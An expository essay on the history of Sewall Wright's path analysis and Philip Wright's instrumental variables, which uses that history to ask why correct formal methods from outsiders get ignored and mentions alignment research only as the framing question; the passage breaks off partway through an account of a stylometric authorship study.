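# Why correct formal methods from outsiders get ignored, and what this means for alignment research

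## What counts as a correct method, an outsider and being ignored

Path analysis is a statistical method that splits the correlation between two quantities into contributions along the arrows of an assumed causal diagram. The American geneticist Sewall Wright published it in 1918. The philosopher Zili Dong writes in *Wright's path analysis* (2024) that it had no notable impact in the first half of the century beyond a couple of applications in educational psychology. Sociologists took it up only in 1966, through the work of Otis Dudley Duncan, though the arithmetic had not changed since 1918. Dong counts the method as the earliest precursor of the causal diagrams that many sciences now use.

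Path analysis is a formal method, meaning a procedure stated in mathematics or diagrams with fixed rules, so that anyone who follows the rules gets the same result. Its history bears on a dispute about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Some of that research is mathematical work released by independent institutes or on internet forums, which academic fields mostly do not count as publication. People who think this work deserves more attention can cite the neglect of Wright's path analysis, while people who think it has had enough can cite neglected ideas that turned out to be wrong. Whether either comparison is fair depends on what "correct", "outsider" and "ignored" mean.

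### Three senses of "correct"

A method is mathematically correct if its conclusions follow from its premises. It is correct for a given application if those premises also hold there. Its results are worth having if they give people information they needed.

The statistician David Freedman gave an example in which these come apart. In Freedman (1987), *As Others See Us*, a quantity X is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and Y always equals X². An investigator who assumes a straight-line relation fits Y = a + bX by least squares, the usual technique for finding the line with the smallest squared errors. Since X averages zero, the slope is

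b = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = E[X³] / E[X²] = 0.

The positive and negative values of X³ cancel, so the slope is zero. The intercept is the average of X², which is 1/3. On a path diagram the arrow from X to Y would carry a zero, and a reader would conclude that changing X does nothing to Y. Yet X determines Y completely, and moving X from 0 to 1 moves Y from 0 to 1. Every step of the calculation is valid, but the assumption of a straight line is false.

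The zero is correct as the average slope over all values of X, since the slope runs from −2 at one end to +2 at the other. But as Freedman pointed out, this average depends on how X is distributed. It can't be used to predict what will happen if someone changes X, which the arrow was meant to show.

Freedman's more realistic example concerns schooling. An investigator regresses the logarithm of income on years of education, gets a coefficient of 0.05, and concludes that an extra year of school raises income by about 5%. The estimate is biased because family background affects both schooling and income. The investigator then adds family background to the model, but age, sex and ability are still missing, and the data can look like a textbook example of regression at every stage. Only knowledge from outside the equations can settle whether the model's causal arrows are right, and Freedman thought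 that social science could not reliably supply it.

By then social scientists used path models widely. Freedman did not believe that the models "have in fact created much new understanding", and ten years later Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, still judged the enterprise unsuccessful, partly because the mathematics tended to obscure the assumptions. This is one statistician's judgement of a large literature. In his 1987 article he argued it from the first chapter of a single book, and he credited Wright and Duncan with having stressed the technique's limits. Dong is more positive about the methods that followed and calls their applications in medicine and social science fruitful. This disagreement shows that uptake (use of a method by people other than its author and the author's students), or the lack of it, is poor evidence of whether a method is correct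 in the two more demanding senses. People who say that a field ignored a correct method have often established only that the mathematics was valid.

### Outsiders and the kinds of neglect

An outsider here is someone without standing in the field that would have to adopt the method, even if they have standing in another field. Wright was a professional geneticist who became one of the founders of population genetics, but he was an outsider to statistics, where Karl Pearson edited the journal *Biometrika* until his death in 1936. Judea Pearl, who developed causal diagrams decades later, was a tenured computer scientist but an outsider to epidemiology.

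An eminent scientist can therefore also be an outsider, and is sometimes wrong. Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, discusses Linus Pauling, a great chemist with no expertise in nutrition, who promoted huge doses of vitamin C and claimed that they could cure cancer. His reputation may have helped him get a hearing, but investigators at the Mayo Clinic tested the claim and reported negative results.

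"Ignored" covers at least three situations. A method may go unread. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, and hardly anyone seems to have mentioned them for 35 years. Or people may read it and reject it, as the leading authorities did with Michael Polanyi's theory, published between 1914 and 1916, of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Or they may understand it and decline to use it, which fairly describes Freedman's position on path analysis. The first situation is the only one in which nobody has judged the method's merits. A rejection may be mistaken, but it leaves reasons that a historian can examine.

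Whether a result was ignored can depend on which scientists one considers. In 1944 the bacteriologist Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. According to Hook, other microbiologists quickly repeated the work in other species. Protein chemists objected that traces of protein might have contaminated the extract. Most geneticists worked on higher organisms and lacked the biochemistry to judge that objection, so they neither accepted nor rejected Avery's claim.

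### Barber, Merton and Stent on resistance

The sociologist Bernard Barber drew attention to the subject in 1961 with an article in *Science*, "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery". He complained in the subtitle that scholars had scrutinised religious and ideological resistance to science, but not resistance from scientists themselves. Barber looked for its sources in ideas, such as existing theories and views about proper method, and in social arrangements, such as professional standing and specialisation. In a 2004 letter on the same subject, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg noted that the article had been cited 173 times.

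The usual objection is that scientists are often right to resist. Polanyi made this case even though other scientists had resisted his own work. He held that a scientific community needs a shared view of the nature of things and must presume that evidence against it is invalid, in the hope that the evidence will later prove false or irrelevant. Otherwise, work by cranks and bunglers would fill the journals. He accepted that some good work would suffer, including his own. His argument supports scepticism as a policy, but it cannot show that any particular rejection was sound. There is also less need to presume that a formal derivation is wrong, because a reader can check it without repeating an experiment, though doubting its assumptions is as reasonable as in any other work.

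Robert Merton, also a sociologist, described how scientific credit is distributed in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have. Eminent scientists receive disproportionate recognition for their contributions, while little-known scientists receive too little for comparable ones. Fame also makes a paper more visible, which matters more than credit to what becomes of a method. The evidence came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who had benefited from the pattern and so had no reason to complain about it.

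Comparable contributions are hard to find. As Merton acknowledged in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the claim requires contributions of much the same quality, a condition that joint papers and independent multiple discoveries come close to meeting. One of his examples is a pair of papers that the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby wrote together and published back to back. The paper with Hubby's name first had about 310 citations, and the one with Lewontin's name first had about 525. The two authors attributed the difference to Lewontin's greater fame among population geneticists. But Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's reported the results of applying it to natural populations, and readers may have cared more about the results. Merton also quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on how colleagues would treat experiments by S. K. Roy, a student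 without a doctorate: "So either the research is no good, or I did it."

Michael Strevens accepts that the Matthew effect exists but, in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (2006), offers an explanation on which it allocates credit fairly, even though scientists themselves, including those who benefit, regard it as a pathology. Prestige also does not govern every decision. Physics Today's *Sociology of Refereeing* reports that, in the archives of *The Physical Review* for 1948 to 1956, younger physicists were more likely than older ones to get their papers accepted, and the physics establishment did not favour its own members. But this study covers only physicists submitting to one physics journal, so it offers little evidence about people from other fields.

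In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that some discoveries are ignored because they are premature, meaning that no series of simple logical steps connects their implications to generally accepted knowledge. Avery was his main example. In the 1940s many biochemists still believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a regular sequence, which would have made it unable to carry information. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery's finding more than a passing mention, although Erwin Chargaff had by then shown that the proportions of the four units vary between species. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reported in 1952 that mostly DNA, and little protein, enters a bacterium during viral infection, geneticists changed their minds within months.

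Stent anticipated the objections that "premature" just means "unappreciated" and that the label can be applied only in hindsight. His criterion concerns a claim's logical connections, not its reception, and he applied it to claims that were still unresolved at the time. One was that an animal could acquire a memory from an injection of extract taken from a trained animal. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check, because no chain of reasoning connected the result to what they knew about the brain. Stent's reply works, but a claim's prematurity doesn't show whether it is true, even if it can explain why a field leaves it alone. Avery's finding and memory transfer were both premature by this test, and only Avery's proved correct. Stent thought scientists were right to leave such claims alone because, according to the publisher's summary of *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a 2002 volume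 of responses to him, false leads would otherwise overwhelm them.

### Candidate explanations for delay

These accounts and Dong's history of path analysis suggest five explanations to consider for each case. The table gives a rough test for each explanation. In the row on notation, a translator is someone who restates a method in terms of the receiving field's language and problems.

| Explanation | Claim | Evidence against it |
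|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary boundary | Potential users do not read or trust the field the method comes from | Similar methods from insiders wait as long |
| Prestige | Readers go by the author's name and institution | Famous authors wait as long as unknown ones |
| Notation | The symbols or diagrams cost too much to learn | Uptake stays slow after a translator restates the method |
| Missing foundations | Nobody has shown when and why the method works | Uptake comes before the proofs |
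| Missing tools or data | Users lack the computing power, software or measurements | Uptake stays slow long after these arrive |

The field may also have judged the method correctly, because its assumptions failed or its results were not worth the trouble. Several explanations may hold at once. Duncan was a sociologist writing for sociologists with sociological examples, so both boundaries between fields and translation could explain his success.

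Dong argues that the delay in adopting path analysis had many causes: Pearson's hostility to the idea of causation, an unfamiliar kind of diagram without rigorous foundations, a notion of cause borrowed from physics, and unspoken doubts about the method's assumptions. He admits that the last is partly speculation. His conclusion that the delay was "inevitable" is stronger than the evidence supports. He dates the rigorous theory of causal diagrams to books of 1993 and 2000, decades after sociologists began using path analysis, so the lack of that theory may have slowed uptake but evidently did not prevent it. He also stresses that early statisticians did not think in terms of models of how data arise. Ronald Fisher laid the groundwork for such thinking in 1922 and 1925, so its absence can explain the early part of the delay much better than the rest.

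### Survivorship bias

Wright, Mendel and Avery were all neglected, and people still tell their stories because they turned out to be right. Drawing conclusions about neglected work from these stories alone would be survivorship bias, the error of looking only at cases that passed some filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field ignores 1,000 new methods, of which 20 are correct in all three senses. Historians later write about ten of the 20 and none of the other 980. Every neglected author in the histories was right, but only 2% of the ignored methods were correct.

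Hook supplies some of the missing cases. Pauling proposed a three-stranded structure for DNA, which other scientists rejected at once because its chemistry contained elementary errors. The electrochemist Martin Fleischmann announced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures, and almost everyone who tried to reproduce it failed. These are not a fair sample either, because Hook took most of his examples from an article that deplored the dismissal of eminent dissenters. Eminent people get their claims tested, while an obscure author with a bad method usually leaves no trace.

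The true rate of wrongful neglect could be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest, partly because an obscure author's good method never becomes a famous case if nobody rediscovers it. Polanyi's theory nearly disappeared this way. He believed that continuing to defend it would have ended his career if he had not also published on more palatable ideas, and other scientists rediscovered it only in the 1950s.

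## Path analysis among statisticians and geneticists, 1918 to 1934

Wright developed path analysis to answer questions about heredity that correlations alone could not settle. As a biology student at the University of Illinois, he heard a talk by the geneticist William Castle, and in 1912 he moved to Castle's department at Harvard. According to *Cause and Correlation in Biology*, a user's guide to path analysis, he invented the method while he was a graduate student. In 1915 he joined the animal husbandry division of the US Department of Agriculture.

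Wright first published path diagrams and path coefficients in 1920, in a study of guinea pigs, so the usual date of 1918 for path analysis is slightly early. In 1918 he used Castle's measurements of rabbit bones to ask whether differences in size come mainly from factors that act on the whole body or on separate parts, and he concluded that the whole-body factors mattered most. Denis and Legerski (2006) point out in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* that the 1918 article contains no path diagram or path coefficients. Wright gave a general account of the method in 1921, in "Correlation and Causation".

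### The guinea-pig study

The guinea pigs had piebald coats, and the pattern varied from one animal to another. Wright wanted to know how much of this variation came from heredity and how much from environment. He could not work this out from the correlation between litter mates, because litter mates share both their parents and their surroundings, and the correlation does not separate the two effects.

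Wright began by drawing a diagram of the causes he assumed, with pictures of the animals' coats where a modern diagram would have letters. Arrows run into each animal's coat pattern (O) from its heredity (H), from the environment that litter mates share before birth (E), and from everything else (D), which he took to be mostly irregularity in development. Other arrows run from each parent's heredity to a germ cell, and from the germ cell to the offspring's heredity.

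Each arrow has a path coefficient, a number that measures the strength of that direct influence. Wright defined it as a ratio of two standard deviations. The top of the ratio is the variation the outcome would show if this one cause varied as much as it does now and all the others stayed constant. The bottom is the outcome's actual variation. Suppose that every quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the causes act independently and in straight lines. Then the diagram amounts to the equation

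O = hH + eE + dD.

The variances of independent quantities add up, and O has a variance of 1, so

h² + e² + d² = 1.

Each squared coefficient is therefore a share of the total variation.

One equation cannot fix three unknowns. Wright got the others from a rule about correlations: the correlation between two quantities is the sum of the contributions of all the paths that connect them, and each contribution is the product of the coefficients along that path. Two litter mates are connected through their father, through their mother and through their shared environment. If b is the coefficient from a parent's heredity to a germ cell, and a is the coefficient from the germ cell to the offspring's heredity, then

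r(litter mates) = habbah + habbah + ee = 2a²b²h² + e².

A single path connects a parent's coat with its offspring's, so

r(parent, offspring) = hbah = abh².

The values of a and b follow from Mendel's laws. Two germ cells completely determine an animal's heredity. In a randomly mating stock they are independent and contribute equally, so a² + a² = 1 and a² is 1/2. A germ cell carries a random half of the parent's genes, so b² is also 1/2. The two correlations then simplify to h²/2 + e² for litter mates and h²/2 for parent and offspring.

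Dong reports Wright's results for the randomly mating stock as 42.2% for heredity and 57.5% for irregular development, which leaves 0.3% for the shared environment. These shares correspond to correlations of 0.211 between parent and offspring and 0.214 between litter mates:

h² = 2 × 0.211 = 0.422
e² = 0.214 − 0.211 = 0.003
d² = 1 − 0.422 − 0.003 = 0.575

Litter mates developed in the same womb at the same time, yet they were hardly more alike than parent and offspring. The estimate for the shared environment is the difference between two nearly equal correlations, so a small error in either could change it by a large factor, but it would still be small. If the litter-mate correlation had been 0.25, the shared environment would have accounted for about 4% of the variation.

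The large share for D was surprising, because D is whatever remains after the other causes. The epidemiologist Davey Smith (2011) quotes Wright's observation that feed, weather and the mother's health are nearly identical for litter mates. Wright attributed most of the remaining variation to "the intangible sort of causes to which the word chance is applied". He also noted that errors in grading the coats would fall into the same remainder. For a later paper, he and his student Herman Chase each graded coats independently and found that such errors contributed little.

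That later paper also allows a check on the 1920 result. Besides the randomly bred stock, Wright and Chase analysed an inbred strain whose members had almost the same genes. If the diagram is right, removing the variation due to heredity should leave the other causes in roughly the same proportions. The middle column below shows that calculation, using the figures that Davey Smith reproduces.

| Source of variation | Randomly bred stock | The same without heredity, rescaled to 100% | Inbred strain |
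|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity | 40% | none | 0% |
| Sex | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Environment common to litter mates | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Factors not common to litter mates | 52% | 87% | 89% |

The agreement is close. It comes from one research group, but it is better evidence than most path models have had, because breeding removed one of the causes from the animals themselves as well as from the model. The guinea-pig study was mathematically correct, and its premises held up reasonably well here, although they were simplifications. The diagram cannot represent a gene that affects the coat differently in different environments, and Dong notes that biologists have since found many such interactions.

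### What the arrowheads do

In 1934 Wright put into words the rule for which paths count. One may go back along the arrows and then forward, "but never forward and then back". A path that goes back and then forward passes through a common cause, as when one traces from one litter mate to the parents and down to the other. Going forward and then back instead passes through a common effect, such as the coat. Heredity and the shared environment both affect the coat, but that is no reason to expect them to be correlated.

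The direction of the arrows therefore enters the arithmetic. Take an outcome X with two independent causes, A and B, and invented coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8. Their squares add up to 1, as they should, and A and B are uncorrelated. Without the arrowheads, the line from A through X to B looks like any other connection, and multiplying along it gives a correlation of 0.48. For correlated causes the total has an extra term, twice the product of both coefficients and their correlation:

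0.6² + 0.8² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.48 = 1.46.

The two causes now seem to explain 146% of the variation in X. The method's first public critic made a mistake of this kind.

### Correlation as a replacement for causation

Correlation began as a search for a cause. In 1877 Francis Galton tried to explain why human heights do not spread out further with every generation. The sons of very tall men are on average closer to ordinary height than their fathers, and Galton supposed that some process in heredity pulled them back. According to Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*, he had given up this idea by 1889, after noticing that the pattern also holds from sons to fathers. In their example, fathers who are 72 inches tall have sons who average 71 inches, but sons who are 71 inches tall have fathers who average about 70.3. Sons cannot cause their fathers' heights, so the pattern needed no causal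 mechanism. Galton was left with a measure of how well either quantity predicts the other, which has the same value in both directions.

Galton's follower Karl Pearson argued that scientists should replace the old idea of cause with correlation. In *The Grammar of Science*, a widely read book on scientific method, he claimed that science can know only sense impressions and the regularities among them. He treated causation as the special case in which a correlation is perfect. Perfect correlation is an ideal limit that nobody observes, so he concluded that "no phenomena are causal."

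Dong notes that Pearson published on correlation from 1896 but first argued for replacing causation with it in 1911, in a new chapter of the third edition of the *Grammar*. By then he had spent ten years at *Biometrika*, the journal he had founded with Galton and the zoologist Raphael Weldon. Dong infers that the philosophy came after the statistical successes and served to defend them.

Wright's work conflicted with this view in several ways. A path diagram begins with unobserved causes, and its arrows have a direction. Wright also called heredity a cause of the coat pattern although it accounted for just 42% of the variation, where Pearson would have seen only an imperfect correlation. Wright's values for a and b came from Mendelian genetics, which Pearson distrusted because its genes were unobservable and it seemed to him inconsistent with Darwin. A follower of Pearson could therefore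 reject the guinea-pig study without judging the algebra.

Other prominent thinkers held opinions similar to Pearson's. The physicist Ernst Mach, who influenced him, thought the old idea of causality clumsy, and in 1912 Bertrand Russell called causation "a relic of a bygone age". They had physics in mind, where the earlier state of a closed system completely determines the later one and the equations do not identify one part as the cause of another. Neither considered whether genetics might need a looser idea of cause.

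### Niles's attack and Wright's reply

Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University, a close follower of Pearson, published two criticisms of path analysis in *Genetics*, in 1922 and 1923. Dong regards them as the only noteworthy criticisms of the method in the first half of the century. Pearson never responded to it.

Niles argued that causation and correlation do not really differ, because they could differ only if a cause made its effect necessary, and nobody had proved that the laws of nature contain any such necessity. Dong is surprised that a genetics journal that Pearson did not directly control printed a purely philosophical objection to a new scientific method.

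Niles also denied that anyone could isolate a causal system. He argued that a complete diagram would have to include the causes of heredity, environment and development, then the causes of those causes, until "we would cover the whole universe". The method's "basic fallacy", in his view, was to assume that a comparatively simple diagram, drawn in advance, could truly represent how several variables act on one another.

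Niles's remaining objection was a set of worked examples in which Wright's method seemed to produce impossible path coefficients. Niles had drawn the diagrams without arrowheads. In his 1923 reply he blamed a draughtsman's error, but Dong is not convinced, because the calculations also ignore the direction of the arrows. Niles also wrote in that reply that he had "never attacked the mathematics", which seemed sound given the assumptions, but that he did not accept the assumptions. This is hard to reconcile with his worked examples, unless he meant the impossible coefficients as a sign that the assumptions must be false.

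Wright answered in 1923 that he had never made "the preposterous claim" that his method could deduce causes from correlations. It combined correlations with what the investigator already knew about causes, and where that knowledge was uncertain, the investigator could use it to work out what a particular hypothesis would imply. He also wrote that investigators can, in practice, satisfactorily isolate a portion of the universe and study causes within it. After seeing Niles's second article, he added a note saying that he was willing to rest his case. Denis and Legerski call the outcome a truce.

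Wright had stronger arguments than Niles on two points. He had said in 1921 that the method needed causal knowledge from other sources, so Niles was wrong if he read it as a way to discover causes. The impossible coefficients came from Niles's misuse of the diagrams.

But Wright did not answer the objection about closing off a system. He asserted that isolation works in practice and gave no rule for telling when it does. Later theorists of causal diagrams showed that an investigator can ignore a system's earlier history if the outside influences on its different variables are statistically independent of one another. For the guinea pigs, it does not matter why one mother was healthier than another, provided that her health was unrelated to the genes for coat pattern. If mothers with whiter coats had also been sicklier, heredity and environment would have been correlated, and the simple sum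 h² + e² + d² would no longer have equalled 1. Niles was right that Wright should have given a reason for ignoring earlier causes, though he asked for too much, since no science traces causes back indefinitely.

Wright later gave a fuller answer to the question of whether causation differs from correlation at all. In *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931), he contrasted the reversible processes of physics with the sequences that biologists study. The pressure and volume of a gas adjust to each other, so a physicist can speak of a functional relation without mentioning cause. Hereditary units affect the animal that carries them, but the animal's characteristics do not affect the units. Wright argued that a treatment that ignores this order leaves out what biologists most want to know. His argument gave working biologists a reason to set aside Pearson's theory of knowledge, though it did not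 refute that theory. Dong understates Wright's interest in philosophical disputes over causation, writing that his works show none and quoting only a brief remark from 1934 in defence of the common-sense view of time.

### The early users

The few people who took up path analysis before 1940 worked mostly on heredity or education. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Wright (2024), animal breeders were at first the method's main users. It suited them because a pedigree is already a path diagram, with every arrow running from parent to offspring, and Mendel's laws give the coefficients. The Academy elected Wright a member in 1934, so by the end of this period he had standing in science at large.

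Barbara Burks was probably the first psychologist to use path analysis. Her 1928 study compared about 200 foster children, adopted at an average age of three months, with about 100 children who lived with their own parents. She tested the intelligence of children and parents and graded each home. Denis and Legerski think she used the method correctly and cautiously, and her footnote on its limits supports them. She wrote that it could not distinguish cause from effect, but that it was "a tool of the nicest precision" where people had good grounds for assuming causes. Max Engelhart also applied path coefficients in educational psychology, in a 1936 article.

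Henry Wallace, a maize breeder and farm editor who later became vice president of the United States, liked path analysis and corresponded with Wright about it. But despite Wright's careful explanations, he could not see how it differed from multiple regression, the standard technique for predicting one quantity from several others.

Wallace's confusion is understandable, because with a single outcome and a set of measured causes, path coefficients are regression coefficients in standard units. The methods differ when the diagram contains an unmeasured cause, or when a measured quantity is a sign of a cause rather than a cause itself. Wright demonstrated this in 1931 with Burks's data.

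| | Adopted children | Own children |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of child's IQ with parents' IQ | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Correlation of child's IQ with home environment | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Regression coefficient for home environment | +0.35 | −0.13 |
| Path coefficient for home environment | +0.29 | about +0.27 |

Parents' IQ and home environment had a correlation of 0.86 in the group of own children, and Wright presumed it was similar in the adoptive homes. Regression of the child's IQ on both quantities gives a coefficient for the home of

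(0.29 − 0.23 × 0.86) / (1 − 0.86²) = +0.35

for the adopted children, and by the same formula −0.13 for the own children. Read as causes, these numbers would mean that a good home raises an adopted child's intelligence and slightly lowers that of the parents' own child. Wright's comment was that they are prediction equations, and that nobody has a right to put a biological interpretation on them.

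Wright's diagram gives the child's IQ two causes, the home and the child's own heredity, which nobody had measured. For adopted children, heredity should be uncorrelated with the foster home, since Burks had found no sign that agencies matched children to homes by intelligence. The path coefficient for the home is then the correlation between the home and the child's IQ, 0.29. Wright drew no arrow from the parents' IQ to the child's, and he could check whether foster parents influence the child only through the home. If they do, the correlation of 0.23 between their IQ and the child's must equal 0.29 times the correlation between their IQ and the home. That last correlation would then be 0.79, reasonably close to the 0.86 that Burks had observed in the other group.

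For the parents' own children, heredity may be correlated with both the home and the parents' IQ. This leaves five unknowns but only four equations, and Wright considered it a merit of the method that it showed the data alone could not determine the answer. He got a fifth equation by assuming that home and heredity have the same relative effects in both groups. The solution gives coefficients of about 0.27 for the home and about 0.90 for heredity. The parents' IQ has a correlation of only 0.42 with the child's heredity, so it was a much better measure of the home than of the child's genes. In the regression it had served as a proxy for both, which is why the home's coefficient was negative.

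The large coefficient for heredity depends on the assumption that heredity is the only influence apart from the measured home. Wright admitted that the adoption data could not separate heredity from environmental factors that Burks had not measured, though he thought heredity was the larger part. Someone who rejected the assumption could still learn that the two regressions do not contradict each other.

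### Hostility or unreadiness

Dong disagrees with Pearl and Mackenzie about why so few people followed these examples. Pearl and Mackenzie say that statistics abandoned causes after Galton, and they describe Pearson as thinking that cause and effect were outdated and unscientific beside the precision of a correlation coefficient. In a passage Dong quotes from their book, they say that the only way to understand how statistics became a "model-blind data-reduction enterprise" is to retell the stories of Galton and Pearson in the light of the modern science of cause and effect. To Dong, they seem to blame the two men for holding back causal inference. He grants that Pearson's hostility mattered but thinks it explains too little. He points out that path analysis starts from correlations, so Galton and Pearson made it possible. The other causes he gives, such as the strange diagrams and the lack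 of models of how data arise, amount to statisticians not being ready for path analysis.

Niles's two articles are the strongest evidence of hostility to path analysis, and nearly all of it on record. He understood that the method rested on prior assumptions about causes, and he rejected it for that reason, on grounds taken from Pearson. Most statisticians published nothing about the method. Pearson's editorship cannot explain their silence, because Wright published in other statistics journals. His 1931 paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and his full exposition of 1934 in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*. Even after Pearson's death, sociologists took 30 years to adopt the method.

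Wallace's case best supports Dong's claim that real progress was too hard at the time. He had no objection to the idea of causes and had the inventor's help, but he still missed the role of the diagram. Burks was an outsider to both genetics and statistics, working decades before anyone made causal diagrams rigorous, yet she learned the method well enough to state its limits in a footnote. The unfamiliar notation clearly made the method harder for readers, but her success is hard to reconcile with Dong's claim.

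The two explanations also overlap. Someone who agreed with Pearson that causation is only correlation would also believe that it has no direction, and so would see no information in an arrowhead. Dong suggests this is one reason Pearson's followers disliked path diagrams. If Dong is right, Niles's philosophy helped make the notation unreadable to him, and a clearer textbook might not have changed his mind.

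Dong's argument from the lack of model-based statistics has a further difficulty. It implies that the prospects for path analysis should have improved once Ronald Fisher supplied such statistics in the 1920s. But Fisher also taught that randomised experiments were the only reliable route to causal knowledge. In such an experiment, chance decides which subjects receive a treatment, so the investigator does not need to know the other causes at work. Path analysis did require that knowledge, so although Fisher's statistics removed one obstacle to it, researchers who could run experiments had little reason to use it.

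Two texts from the period support Dong's more speculative suggestion, that scientists had unspoken doubts about the method's assumptions. In the footnote where Burks praises the method's precision, she also writes that it is "limited by the rarity with which we have actual knowledge of causal relations" (quoted in Denis and Legerski). Wright agreed in 1931, writing that investigators often could not make their causal ideas definite enough to draw, and that when they could, the diagram was "only too likely" to have more unknowns than knowns.

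His own attempt to extend the IQ analysis back by one generation shows how quickly the demands grew. The diagram now had twelve paths and needed twelve equations. Mendelian theory gave one, the observed correlations gave three, the requirement that causes account for all the variation gave four, and the adoption data gave one. To get the other three, he first tried assuming that conditions had been the same in the parents' generation, but this was mathematically impossible. He then made a weaker assumption about the two generations, adjusted two quantities to agree as closely as possible, and gave one coefficient a small arbitrary value. He reported the results only to the nearest 0.05.

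Wright, the inventor of path analysis, was working with unusually good data. Animal breeders had pedigrees and Mendel's laws, and Burks had adoptions that separated children from their parents' homes. Most people who worked with correlations in the 1920s had nothing comparable. That was a good reason to pass over path analysis, whether or not they shared Pearson's view of causes, but few of them recorded their reasons, so nobody can say how many had this one in mind.

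## How path analysis reached economics and sociology

Sewall Wright was the first to apply path analysis to economics. In *Corn and Hog Correlations*, he studied how the corn crop affects the market for hogs. He did the work at the Department of Agriculture during the First World War, but the department did not publish it until January 1925.

One unconfirmed story about the delay is that the department's economists held the paper back until Henry A. Wallace stepped in. This is possible, since Wallace took an interest in Wright's method and his father was Secretary of Agriculture from 1921 to 1924. But the economist James Stock, in *The History of IV Regression*, writes only that the work was slow to get into print, and mentions neither Wallace nor any opposition. The story is therefore weak evidence that economists shut out an outsider.

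The paper also did not solve the hardest problem in the statistics of markets, which is that supply and demand determine price and quantity together. Wright wrote in a footnote that path coefficients, as they then stood, could not handle such simultaneous relations. His father published a solution three years later.

### Supply, demand and external factors

The economist Philip Wright taught for twenty years at a small college in Illinois, then worked at Harvard, the US Tariff Commission and what became the Brookings Institution. In 1915 he reviewed a book by Henry Moore, who had found that the price of pig iron rises with the quantity sold and had called this a new type of demand curve. Philip replied that demand had probably shifted while supply conditions stayed the same, so Moore had traced a supply curve. He warned that ironmasters who doubled their output expecting prices to rise would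 be disappointed.

An invented butter market shows the difficulty. Suppose that a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity people buy by 0.5% and raises the quantity farmers sell by 1.5%. These numbers, −0.5 and 1.5, are the elasticities of demand and supply. Write P for price and Q for quantity, both in per cent above or below normal, and D and S for shifts in demand and supply:

Q = −0.5P + D
Q = 1.5P + S

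Both equations hold at once, so P = (D − S)/2. Good weather sets S to +8 and bad weather sets it to −8. Margarine is a substitute for butter, so a high margarine price sets D to +8 and a low one sets it to −8.

| Season | Weather | Margarine price | Butter price | Butter quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | high | 0 | +8 |
| 2 | good | low | −8 | −4 |
| 3 | bad | high | +8 | +4 |
| 4 | bad | low | 0 | −8 |

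An analyst who fits a line to the last two columns gets a slope of ΣPQ/ΣP² = 64/128 = +0.5, which is neither the supply elasticity nor the demand elasticity. If the line were a demand curve, people would buy more butter when it costs more.

The weather column solves the problem. Between bad and good seasons, the average price falls by 8 points and the average quantity rises by 4. Weather shifts only supply, and good and bad seasons each occur once with expensive margarine and once with cheap margarine, so the shifts in demand cancel out. The demand elasticity is therefore 4/(−8), or −0.5. Margarine prices shift only demand, so comparing cheap and expensive margarine in the same way gives a supply elasticity of 12/8, or 1.5.

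Philip set out the general method in Appendix B of *The Tariff on Animal and Vegetable Oils* (1928). To find the demand elasticity η, start from Q = ηP + D, multiply every term by an external factor B, such as the weather, and add up the results over all the observations:

ΣBQ = ηΣBP + ΣBD.

If B is unrelated to demand, the last sum is zero and η = ΣBQ/ΣBP. Economists now call B an instrumental variable, or instrument.

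The formula is correct only if B has no effect on demand, and data on price and quantity cannot confirm this. Suppose good weather also lowers the demand for butter by 2% and bad weather raises it by 2%. The average price now falls by 10 points from bad seasons to good ones, but the quantity rises by only 1 point, so the formula gives −0.1 even though the true elasticity is still −0.5.

The appendix gives a second derivation using path coefficients. Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2025) point out in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* that the diagram avoids a loop between price and quantity by treating the unobserved states of supply and demand as causes of both. The margarine price then affects both quantity and price through the same first arrow, from margarine to demand. Dividing its correlation with one by its correlation with the other cancels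 that arrow's coefficient, and a change of units then gives the earlier formula.

Philip applied the method to butter and flaxseed. He also tried a cruder method, which sorted pairs of successive observations by whether price and output had moved in the same direction.

| | External factors | Cruder method |
|---|---|---|
| Butter, supply | 1.43 | 1.65 |
| Butter, demand | −0.62 | −0.53 |
| Flaxseed, supply | 2.39 | 1.88 |
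| Flaxseed, demand | −0.80 | −0.81 |

The two methods give fairly similar results, but they use the same data, which included the abnormal prices of the war years. The figure of −0.80 is an average of six computations with different external factors, two of which came out slightly beyond −1. Philip warned readers not to put too much confidence in the numbers, but he thought they showed that a duty would raise American production substantially and raise the price by considerably less than the duty.

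### Who wrote Appendix B

The appendix follows 285 pages of detail about oils and is far more mathematical than the rest of the book. Because it also uses path coefficients, several historians credited it to Sewall. *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?* (Stock and Trebbi, 2003) tested this attribution by comparing the two men's prose.

They took 45 blocks of about 1,000 words each from works of known authorship, 25 by Philip and 20 by Sewall. They added six blocks from the appendix and three from the book's first chapter, which everyone accepts as Philip's. For each block, they measured the frequency of 69 common words and 18 features of grammar. Philip used "now" 1.6 times per 1,000 words, for example, and Sewall only 0.1 times. Ordinary regression was useless because there were more measures than known blocks, so they condensed the measures into a few weighted averages. They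 also ran a separate analysis that gave most weight to the measures on which the two men differed most.

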